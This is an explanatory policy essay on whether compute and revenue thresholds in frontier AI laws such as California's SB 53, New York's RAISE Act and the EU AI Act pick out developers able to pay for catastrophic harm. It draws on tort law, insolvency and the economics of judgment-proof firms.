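# Compute and revenue thresholds and AI developers' ability to pay for catastrophic harm

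## What would it mean for a threshold to test solvency?

Several governments now place extra duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most of these duties concern disclosure, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks or reporting serious incidents to the state. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have such laws, and a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives would add a federal one, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

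Lawmakers have mostly used numbers to decide which companies these laws cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group that the state's governor convened, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule: compare some quantity with a fixed value, and apply more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Similarly, the Federal Reserve supervises US banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets. In AI law, this kind of threshold is called a frontier threshold, and the quantities in use or under discussion include the computing that goes into a model, the cost of that computing, and the developer's revenue.

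All of these tend to rise with a company's size, and large companies tend to have money. So a frontier threshold might separate the developers that could pay for a catastrophe from those that could not, whether or not anyone designed it to. A rule that does this is an ability-to-pay screen. If the thresholds work as one, people harmed by the most powerful models could expect to collect what a court awards them. Otherwise, victims bear some of the loss, or taxpayers do if a government steps in.

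### Compute, cost and revenue

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, usually written as FLOP, for floating-point operations. The law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled, and a chip's speed to the car's speed. American law repeatedly uses the figure of 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. That is roughly five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023.

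The standard example of a compute threshold is in the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, added a training-cost threshold. It would have covered a model above 10^26 operations only if the computing had cost more than $100 million. California's later law, SB 53, has a revenue threshold. Its strictest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a developer above 10^26 operations that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

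None of these measures solvency in the accounting sense. Training cost is money the developer has already spent. Revenue is a year's sales before expenses, so a company can have high revenue and still lose money. To judge whether a developer could pay a large debt, one would look at its assets, existing debts, and insurance.

### How a victim gets paid

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that seven families sued frontier AI developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Such cases are brought under tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. The frontier statutes add little to tort law. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. The statute leaves existing remedies in place, so someone hurt by a model would normally still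 need a tort claim.

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a company whose researchers test a new model by prompting it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment and damages property around the world. In a negligence case, the owners of the affected machines must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their losses. If the company took reasonable care, it owes them nothing, even though the worm escaped.

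Strict liability removes that defense, so whoever caused the harm pays even if they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a bystander struck by rubble from a dynamite blast and someone whose neighbor's pet tiger bites off their hand. American courts reserve this form of strict liability for activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, though they note that judges are reluctant to add new activities. Some states might also treat AI systems as products, which would then fall under separate rules that are stricter in some states than in others.

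If victims win a lawsuit against a developer, the company owes the judgment. Under limited liability, its shareholders can, as a rule, lose only what they invested in their shares, so they do not have to cover any shortfall. The same protection normally covers a parent corporation, unless it has given a guarantee or a court finds one of the rare grounds for setting the protection aside. A developer with wealthy owners may therefore still be unable to pay for the harm it causes.

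A company that cannot meet its debts is insolvent, and in bankruptcy its creditors divide its assets. In a hypothetical case, a developer has assets that would sell for $3 billion. It owes $1 billion to a lender whose loan is secured on its computing equipment, $2 billion to suppliers and other ordinary creditors, and $10 billion to the victims of an accident. The secured lender takes its $1 billion first. That leaves $2 billion for $12 billion of claims, or about 17 cents on the dollar, before legal costs. The victims get roughly $1.7 billion. The shareholders lose their whole investment, but about $8.3 billion of the victims' claims still goes unpaid.

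Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that much of what AI startups own is intangible, such as algorithms and brand, or consists of the knowledge of staff who can leave. These assets are hard to turn into cash when a firm defaults, so the price investors would pay for a share of a healthy company is a poor guide to what creditors could recover from it after a disaster.

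Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it has too few reachable assets to pay the damages a court could award. A developer with $3 billion of such assets and no other debts could pay a $500 million claim in full but would be judgment-proof against a $10 billion one. A solvency test therefore has to specify the size of the catastrophe. Two existing figures differ enough that the same developer might pass at one and fail at the other. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by a single incident involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, uses about $20 billion, which he takes to be the most that commercial insurers could feasibly cover for one firm.

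The other source of money is liability insurance. The developer pays a premium, and the insurer pays the developer's liabilities up to a maximum total, the policy limit. Many policies also have a lower limit for any one claim. In Trout's example, a company with a $5 million per-claim limit faces 50 lawsuits over a single data breach. The insurer owes at most $5 million in total, because all the lawsuits arise from one event. Policies also contain exclusions, clauses that remove a named kind of loss from the cover. Trout considers it all but certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. These categories include much of what people worry about in AI catastrophes.

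Developers may not be able to close these gaps by buying insurance. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) describes AI companies that could not get enough cover and have considered "self-insuring", which means setting aside investors' money for future claims. Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own funds toward a $1.5 billion settlement. Self-insuring in this way adds nothing to what the company and its investors already have.

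In a rough formula, D is the damages owed to victims, A is what they can recover from the developer's assets after other creditors are paid, and I is what insurers pay. Victims collect the smaller of D and A + I, and the developer can pay if A + I is at least D. Even if it can, D may be far less than the harm done, because victims may be unable to prove what caused their losses and because judges sometimes limit liability when the total looks enormous.

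Insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that a developer has less incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. The higher the policy limit, the larger the potential effect. Insurers counter this by charging riskier customers more, leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, and inspecting safety practices. A judgment-proof developer has a similarly weak incentive even without insurance, because losses beyond its assets fall on strangers who have no contract with it and cannot inspect its safety practices.

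### Causing harm, complying and paying

People who call developers "large" or "well-resourced" often conflate three abilities: to cause great harm, to afford to comply with a law, and to pay damages.

The ability to cause great harm depends mainly on what a model can do and how people get access to it. Training compute is a proxy for this because models generally become more capable as developers train them with more of it. But the proxy can miss dangerous specialized tools, which can need far less compute than a large chatbot. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool. When researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including some known chemical agents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the Chinese developer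 DeepSeek as proof that a small organization can build an influential and potentially risky model.

Complying takes staff, testing, legal advice and paperwork, and a common argument for setting thresholds high is that it spares small companies this burden. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists several merits of training compute, including that it indicates a developer's resources and capacity to comply. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) prefer regulating companies to regulating models, and give $1 billion a year in AI research spending as an example threshold. They also argue that a high threshold would keep burdens off startups and let regulators focus their limited attention on the firms that need it.

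Paying damages for a catastrophe would cost far more than compliance. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is a thousandth of the minimum property damage in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. A company that can afford a compliance department may be far from able to pay for the kind of accident that department is meant to prevent.

Real companies can have one of these abilities without the others. A small laboratory with a dangerous biology model can cause harm but can neither comply nor pay. A supermarket chain could comply and could pay a large judgment, but it has no dangerous model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that a threshold on company size can cover big firms from other industries that are only trying out AI. Choosing a measure does little to settle which ability a threshold tests. Under a proposal in Lawfare, if one frontier developer caused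 more damage than it could pay for, all the others would have to cover the rest, in shares set by a formula that could include compute and revenue from AI products. The formula would use these quantities to measure riskiness, and the scheme is based on the assumption that a frontier developer may run out of money.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim that the thresholds are really solvency tests could be about motives, about which firms end up above the thresholds, or about which firms are allowed to operate, and each version needs its own evidence.

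**Lawmakers intended an ability-to-pay screen.** This claim can be checked against the legislative record. A committee analysis that derived the revenue figure from the likely size of damages would count strongly in favor, as would a sponsor's explanation that victims need a defendant with money. A record that explains the thresholds by model capability or compliance costs would count against it, as would the absence of any requirement to hold insurance. Some early evidence counts against it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) says that a revenue threshold, then set at $100 million, was included "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The enacted statute is less clear, because it calls for a definition that reaches "well-resourced" developers, a term that fits either purpose. Silence about damages would be weak evidence, because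 legislators do not write down every motive.

**The thresholds in fact pick out the firms that can pay.** This could be true even if no lawmaker intended it. To test it, one would fix a value for D, sort developers by whether they are above or below the threshold, and check their accounts and insurance policies. The evidence supports the claim if nearly every developer above the threshold could cover D and most of those below could not. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten, so even one that could not pay would be a serious failure rate. The claim would also be weaker if the firms above the threshold that can pay are all old technology giants whose money comes from advertising or software. Crossing the threshold would then be weak evidence that the next developer to do so could pay.

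**The thresholds keep out firms that cannot pay.** Many industries have a financial responsibility rule, under which a firm must show insurance, a bond, a guarantee or sufficient assets before it may operate. Compulsory car insurance is a familiar example. A provision that barred developers from training or releasing a model without proof of funds would establish the claim directly. Without such a provision, the claim might still hold in practice if only developers with deep reserves can afford to build a dangerous model. Poorly funded developers lawfully releasing powerful models would be evidence against it.

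SB 53 appears to undermine this last version because it gives developers with less revenue lighter duties. A developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations but has revenue of $500 million or less must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents. It does not have to publish the full risk framework, and it is free to release the model. The remaining practical barrier is the expense of a training run that size. But a startup can cover that expense with investors' money, and whatever it spends on training is no longer available to pay victims who sue.

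## Why did lawmakers choose these thresholds?

Lawmakers have left a fairly full record of why they chose frontier thresholds. Most of it concerns which models might be dangerous and which companies can afford to comply. The main exception is a clause in California's vetoed SB 1047.

In the table below, "proof of funds" is short for a financial responsibility rule.

| Law or bill | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Liability and proof of funds |
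|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown capability, outside audits, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of the cost of the training compute; 30% for repeat violations | State could seek damages; courts could reach affiliated companies; no proof of funds |
| SB 53, California (2025) | More than 10^26 operations; revenue over $500 million for the full duties | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | $1 million per violation | Existing law; no proof of funds |
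| RAISE Act, New York (as amended 2026) | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus a filing on ownership and a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | Existing law; no new private right to sue; no proof of funds |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations (a presumption) | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Separate liability law; no proof of funds |
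| FRONTIER Act, US House (as introduced July 2026) | More than 10^26 operations; over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, incident reports; continuing outside assessment of the very largest developers | $1 million per violation per day | Registration requires ownership details and a fee, with no proof of funds |

### SB 1047 and the $100 million model

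State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 at first used only a compute threshold. Critics objected that ordinary developers would cross 10^26 operations as computing got cheaper, and Ball and Ramakrishnan report that a later amendment added the $100 million condition to address this. The compute figure was a rough guess at how much compute the generation of models after GPT-4 would use. They point out that no research shows that models above it are especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

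The cost condition also helped to reassure opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, called the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models trained with more than $100 million of computing.

That version of the bill did let the attorney general seek damages for people harmed by a violation, along with a fine of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

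Courts could also disregard the legal separation between a developer and its affiliates, meaning companies under common control, and hold them jointly liable if the group had structured itself to avoid liability unreasonably or if the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties. This clause is the best evidence in the record that anyone drafting a frontier law worried that a defendant might be unable to pay. But it could help only where a richer affiliate existed, so it would not have helped with an independent startup that had spent its investors' money on training.

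Governor Gavin Newsom also criticized the thresholds in his veto message, writing that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous and that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

### How SB 53 arrived at $500 million

Despite that objection, Wiener's second bill ended up covering fewer companies. As of early July 2025, SB 53 had only the compute threshold, and the attorney general could redefine a "large developer" from 2027. According to the committee's *SB 53* (2025), the new definition had to apply to "well-resourced" developers at the frontier. If the attorney general concluded that poorer developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to send the legislature a proposal and could not bring those developers under the law by itself. The drafters therefore probably did not have compensation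 in mind, even though "well-resourced" might suggest a concern with assets. They made it difficult to add poorer developers, which are the most likely to leave victims unpaid.

The revenue condition entered the bill that month, after the California working group had concluded that compute works best as a first filter that is easy to apply. The committee proposed a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue, a figure that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had recently used in its own proposal for transparency rules. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists the increase among changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Other changes on the list dropped the independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and gave developers below the revenue threshold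 a lighter reporting duty.

The $500 million figure came out of a negotiation over regulatory burden. The increase moved the threshold toward richer companies. But a lawmaker trying to ensure that companies could pay for a catastrophe would have started from its cost, which is $1 billion or more in property damage under the bill, and then worked out what resources a company would need to cover it. The stated reasons for the two revenue figures include no such calculation.

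SB 53's enacted definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, also count the revenue of a developer's affiliates toward the $500 million threshold. A laboratory with few sales of its own therefore takes on the full duties if it belongs to a large company. But SB 53 has no counterpart to SB 1047's clause on corporate structures, so the affiliates whose revenue put the laboratory over the threshold would not normally have to pay its victims.

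### New York's financial regulator

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, cut these to $1 million and $3 million and set the same compute and revenue thresholds as California. The amendment takes effect on January 1, 2027. In its findings, the legislature wrote that its intent was "to create more transparency".

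New York made the unusual choice of putting oversight in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The department routinely checks that insurers have enough capital to pay claims, but the RAISE Act doesn't give it the power to do something similar for AI developers.

A new office in the department receives incident reports and summaries of developers' risk assessments. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay its share of the office's costs before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This resembles a financial responsibility rule in that a company must meet a condition before it may lawfully operate, but the statement's listed contents are names, addresses, major owners and contact people. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus whatever it owes toward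 the office's costs.

The office might be able to ask developers what insurance they hold, because it decides what other information the statement must contain and may write rules to carry out the Act. But finding that a developer was judgment-proof would not give the office the power to make the developer raise capital or buy insurance.

### Illinois and the threshold that runs the other way

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

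Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have given developers protection from liability if their model took more than $100 million of computing to train. In SB 1047, crossing the same dollar threshold instead exposed a developer to state lawsuits and fines.

If crossing SB 3444's $100 million cost threshold really did show that a developer could pay, the bill would have excused the companies with the money and left the rest fully liable, including those most likely to be judgment-proof. Victims would have lost the claims that were worth the most. A cost threshold can be a reasonable way to identify the leading developers, but lawmakers can use it to impose a duty or grant a privilege, whatever number they choose.

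### Two reasons for counting compute

Outside the legislatures, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for using compute. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. A developer that uses less compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a weaker model. Researchers have also found that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as training compute rises, a pattern known as a scaling law. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have more potential for harm.

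One advantage they list, which they call cost-tracking, is that training compute is proportional to what a developer pays for computing. A compute threshold therefore lets regulators focus on the best-resourced companies and minimize the burden on smaller ones.

By one calculation, an Nvidia A100 chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^26 operations would therefore take about 526,000 chip-weeks, or 88 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $1 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $88 million. A company that can spend that much on training can presumably also afford safety tests.

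This works only while compute prices don't fall. If newer chips do the same computation for a quarter of the price, the run costs $22 million, and smaller companies start to cross the threshold. Heim and Koessler treat this as a reason to raise the threshold over time. They also note that better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether it matters more to cover dangerous models or to exempt small companies.

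Drafters facing that choice have tended to protect small companies. SB 1047 would have let a state body revise the compute threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million training-cost threshold. The committee acknowledged that if models of that size became cheaper to train and proved dangerous, only new legislation could bring them back under the law. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, allows a federal official to raise its thresholds but not to lower them.

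Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as an initial filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. Test results would then determine what precautions a developer must take. After the SB 1047 veto, the AI policy publication Transformer defended the same two-stage design in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. It argued that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin many startups, whereas a compute threshold ensures that testing is "only forced on those who can afford it".

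This argument is about ability to pay, which may explain why the thresholds can look like solvency rules. But the expense it refers to is a round of safety tests. In making the argument, neither Transformer nor Heim and Koessler claims that a developer above the thresholds could also compensate the victims of a disaster.

### The case for looking at the company

In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that expensive training doesn't show that a company is rich, because startups raise large sums in order to pay for the training they need to compete with the big platforms. They write for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that backs the kind of startups they want to exempt.

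They also think regulators would struggle to work out how much a model cost. One company may spend $10 million refining a model that another company spent $40 million to create. Their most extreme example is a small model that DeepSeek made by retraining Meta's Llama. The final training run probably cost less than $1,000, but a total that included both companies' related research would be closer to $1 billion. The same model could therefore be above or below a $100 million threshold, depending on which costs the regulator counted.

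Appenzeller and Perault propose using revenue instead, because a company with enough of it can hire lawyers and accountants. They concede that revenue can be misleading, since a startup may have substantial sales but need nearly all the money for training, leaving little for compliance. This is a bigger problem for a solvency test than for a test of whether a company can afford compliance, because a legal department costs very little compared with a catastrophe. They therefore suggest very high thresholds, such as the $100 billion in revenue that a Texas legislator proposed. A threshold that high would probably identify companies able to pay a large judgment, but their aim is to exempt startups.

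In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan also want lawmakers to consider the company, though their main complaint is that training compute has become a worse guide to capability. Their example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the same month as the SB 1047 veto. The model reasons through a question before answering and does better when it has more computing time to do so. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Training compute is also getting harder to measure. Regulators would have to decide, for example, whether to count failed runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data.

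A law that applied to companies would avoid many of these disputes. It could also cover activities that have little to do with any one model, such as protecting secret algorithms or watching for sabotage by employees. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare their approach to the regulation of banks and insurers. Solvency is a central concern in that regulation, but they draw the comparison because financial products are risky and change quickly, which makes the firm a more stable target for regulation than the product.

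### The bills in Congress

Federal drafters first used California's threshold. According to ArcaMax, a June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have placed its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, moved closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea by also counting AI spending. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, and must also hire a licensed outside organization to continually assess its safety practices.

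The "large" category suggests that lawmakers chose the thresholds to identify developers that may pose a danger, rather than those able to pay for harm. A company could qualify with $51 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, or nearly $20 spent for every dollar of sales. Anyone screening for solvency would see that as a warning sign, but the drafters impose duties because a company spending that much on AI may be building something dangerous. This reading also fits the bill's test for revising the thresholds, which is that they should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not.

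In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the bill focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models, and that regulation must keep pace "without undermining American innovation". His cosponsor Scott Franklin says not every developer should face the same rules.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two other proposals go further. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. None of the three is law. The SAFE AI Act would give some victims a stronger claim, but they would still find it hard to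 collect from a company without assets.

### Europe keeps liability separate

The EU AI Act's threshold for its strictest duties is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate a model for those duties based on other criteria, which the California committee's analysis quotes: the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost, time and energy of training, the results of capability tests, and the number of users. Training cost is the only financial criterion, and it is used to measure the model's size. The criteria don't include the developer's assets, debts or insurance.

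The Act does scale its fines to company size. A provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the money goes to public authorities, not to victims.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people sue over harm from AI. It would have given them access to evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

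That leaves national tort law and the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, for losses such as death, injury, damage to their property, or the destruction of their data. A business whose systems went down would need another basis for a claim.

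This directive has no compute threshold. A developer that trains a defective model with 10^23 operations owes compensation on the same terms as one that used 10^26, and the directive does not require either to carry insurance. Its drafters foresaw that a liable company might be insolvent, so they allowed member states to compensate victims through existing or new national schemes, preferably without public money, but did not require them to set up any.

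## Why does a firm that cannot pay take too little care?

A developer's lack of assets leaves victims partly unpaid and also makes accidents more likely, because a company decides how much to spend on safety partly based on what an accident would cost it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone who has $30,000 and might cause an accident leading to a $100,000 judgment. For that person, a $100,000 judgment is no worse than a $30,000 one, since either would take everything they have.

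Shavell's article contains the standard mathematical model of the problem. Summers (1983), in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, had already analyzed a simpler version in which there is no insurance and people care only about their average outcome.

### The model

A simplified version has four symbols:

- x is what a firm spends on care in a year, such as testing, security, or the revenue it gives up by delaying a release.
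- p(x) is the probability of a catastrophe that year. It falls as x rises, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before.
- L is the harm if the catastrophe happens.
- A is what the firm has to lose, ignoring insurance for now.

Liability is strict, courts award the full L, and the firm cares only about its average costs.

The best level of spending on care for society is the x that minimizes x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that level, one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A firm whose assets A are less than L can lose only A, so it minimizes x + p(x)A instead. Each dollar of care saves the firm less than it saves society, so the firm spends too little.

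Suppose that L is $50 billion and p(x) = 2% × exp(−x/$100 million). With no safety spending, the chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent a year, and each additional $69 million halves the remaining risk. The first $1 million lowers the annual probability by about 0.02 percentage points, which prevents roughly $10 million of expected harm. But a firm can lose only what it has, so the same $1 million saves a firm with $10 billion only about $2 million. It saves a firm with $5 billion about $1 million, which is no more than the firm spent, so that firm has no reason to start.

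| Firm's assets | Yearly spending on care | Yearly risk left | Firm's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $230 million | 0.2% | $330 million | $330 million |
| $20 billion | $139 million | 0.5% | $239 million | $389 million |
| $10 billion | $69 million | 1% | $169 million | $569 million |
| $5 billion | Nothing | 2% | $100 million | $1 billion |
| $3 billion | Nothing | 2% | $60 million | $1 billion |

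Only the firm in the first row spends the best amount on safety. The $5 billion firm spends $230 million a year less, which adds $900 million a year in expected harm.

Once the potential harm L exceeds the firm's assets, further increases in L also have no effect on how much the firm spends on care. If L were $500 billion, the socially optimal spending on care would be $461 million, twice as much as before, but the firm with $10 billion in assets would still spend $69 million.

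The formula for p(x) is only an illustration. Nobody has measured how an AI developer's safety spending changes the chance of a catastrophe, and a different curve would give different amounts. The $5 billion cutoff is especially sensitive to how much the first precautions achieve. If some precautions are nearly free and very effective, even a firm with few assets will take them. Shavell proves more generally that, under strict liability, a firm takes no care if its assets are low enough, and that above that level its care rises with its assets.

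### Which projects go ahead

Limited assets also affect whether a firm takes on a risky project at all. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, just because it can't lose more than the $100 million.

In the numerical example, safety and accidents cost society $330 million a year even with the best precautions, so a project is worth doing only if it brings in more than that before those costs are counted. The firm with $5 billion will go ahead with any project that brings in more than $100 million a year. It would therefore accept a project that brings in $200 million, which a firm with $50 billion would turn down. If the two firms compete, the poorer one has a cost advantage of $230 million a year.

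Insurance could correct this by making the firm pay for the whole risk through its premiums, but a poor firm has little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne. Full cover for the $5 billion firm would cost $100 million a year at a fair price, assuming the insurer could verify that the firm spent $230 million on care. The firm would then pay $330 million in total to remove an expected loss of $100 million.

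People who dislike risk may still insure if they have enough to protect, but Shavell finds that those who care only about average outcomes will not. This is one reason proposed remedies tend to be compulsory, such as the two compared in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005).

### Negligence changes the calculation

A negligence rule gives a firm a much stronger reason to meet the legal standard of care than strict liability does, because a firm that meets the standard owes nothing. Under strict liability, more care only makes a payout less likely.

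Suppose a court sets the standard of care at the best level, $230 million a year. A firm with $20 billion in assets would face expected costs of $239 million if it kept spending what it spends under strict liability. Meeting the standard is slightly cheaper, so the firm meets it, and the yearly risk falls from 0.5 to 0.2 percent. Below about $18.4 billion in assets, being negligent is cheaper, so the firm with $10 billion still spends only $69 million.

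Negligence may lose this advantage in a real court. Victims normally have to show that proper care would have prevented the accident, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2008) show in *Disappearing Defendants versus Judgment-Proof Injurers* that negligence can then be worse for society than strict liability. In the example, even a careful firm has a 0.2 percent risk. If the $20 billion firm runs a 0.5 percent risk, proper care would have prevented only three-fifths of its accidents, and it pays only for those. Its expected costs when negligent fall to $199 million, less than the cost of meeting the standard, so it goes back to spending $139 million on care.

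Negligence liability also does nothing to discourage projects whose risks outweigh their benefits. Even a rich firm can ignore the remaining risk when deciding whether to go ahead, as long as it meets the standard of care.

### When safety spending uses up the assets

Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money, so it does not reduce what the firm has left to pay victims. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, drops that assumption and finds that a firm facing possible bankruptcy may take too much care or too little. A richer firm does not necessarily take more care than a poorer one.

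An accident bad enough to bankrupt the firm would take whatever money it had not already spent. Some of the money it spends on safety would otherwise have gone to victims, so the victims in effect subsidize that spending.

The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of an accident. In the numerical example that probability is never more than 2 percent, so the subsidy is at most two cents on the dollar. It raises the $10 billion firm's spending from $69.3 million to $69.6 million. A firm would spend too much only if the money it had left after paying for safety fell short of $50 billion by less than about $100 million. Beard's reversal could matter a great deal for a firm with a one-in-three chance of causing a ruinous accident, but it has little effect when catastrophes are rare.

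According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, negligence produces more care than strict liability if care takes effort rather than money, as Shavell assumes, but strict liability produces more if care costs money. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle which rule works better for firms that cannot pay.

### Reputation and the fear of bankruptcy

Firms have reasons besides liability to avoid accidents. Customers may leave, and a disaster can destroy the value of a brand or a research team that no creditor could have sold. The owners of a highly valued startup may therefore have much more to lose than victims could collect, and they may take more care than one would expect from its saleable assets alone. But once an accident is bad enough to wipe out the company, the owners lose nothing more if it is ten times worse.

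Concern for reputation encourages care most when the people at risk are customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Trout finds that market pressure does much less to prevent accidents that hurt outsiders. He also expects that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. The developer responsible would bear only part of that damage, so it would have too little reason to prevent the accident.

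Managers may be more cautious than shareholders because bankruptcy could cost them their jobs, while shareholders can spread their money over many companies. But managers can protect themselves without making the firm's work safer. *Growing Out of Trouble* (Gormley and Matsa, 2010) studied companies that learned their workers had been exposed to newly identified carcinogens. Those with weak balance sheets were especially likely to respond by buying large, unrelated businesses, which gave them other sources of income.

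A firm that can pay may also take too little care. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing*, Shapira and Zingales used internal documents from the chemical company DuPont to study pollution that eventually cost it around $1 billion. DuPont could pay, but they conclude that polluting was a rational decision at the time, given a reasonable estimate of the chance of getting caught, even if prevention would have cost less than the harm to people's health. In the model's terms, a firm with ample A will still take too little care if it expects to pay only some of the time.

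### Evidence from polluters

The best evidence that limited exposure to liability changes behavior comes from American environmental law. The federal Superfund law makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay for cleanup, which can cost more than they have. Lyondell Chemical faced a claim of $4.8 billion, and the mining company Asarco faced one of $3.6 billion. Both filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered a fraction of what it claimed.

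When a subsidiary cannot pay, the government may try to collect from its parent. Federal appeals courts used to disagree about when the parent was liable. In some regions, it was liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. In others, the government generally had to show that the parent had abused the corporate form, for example by committing fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests used in the first group of regions. Parents there gained protection, while the law changed much less in the rest of the country.

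Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this as a natural experiment, comparing plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003, including plants with the same parent. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. After the ruling, toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5 to 9 percent at the affected plants relative to the others, and by about 17 percent at those with publicly traded parents.

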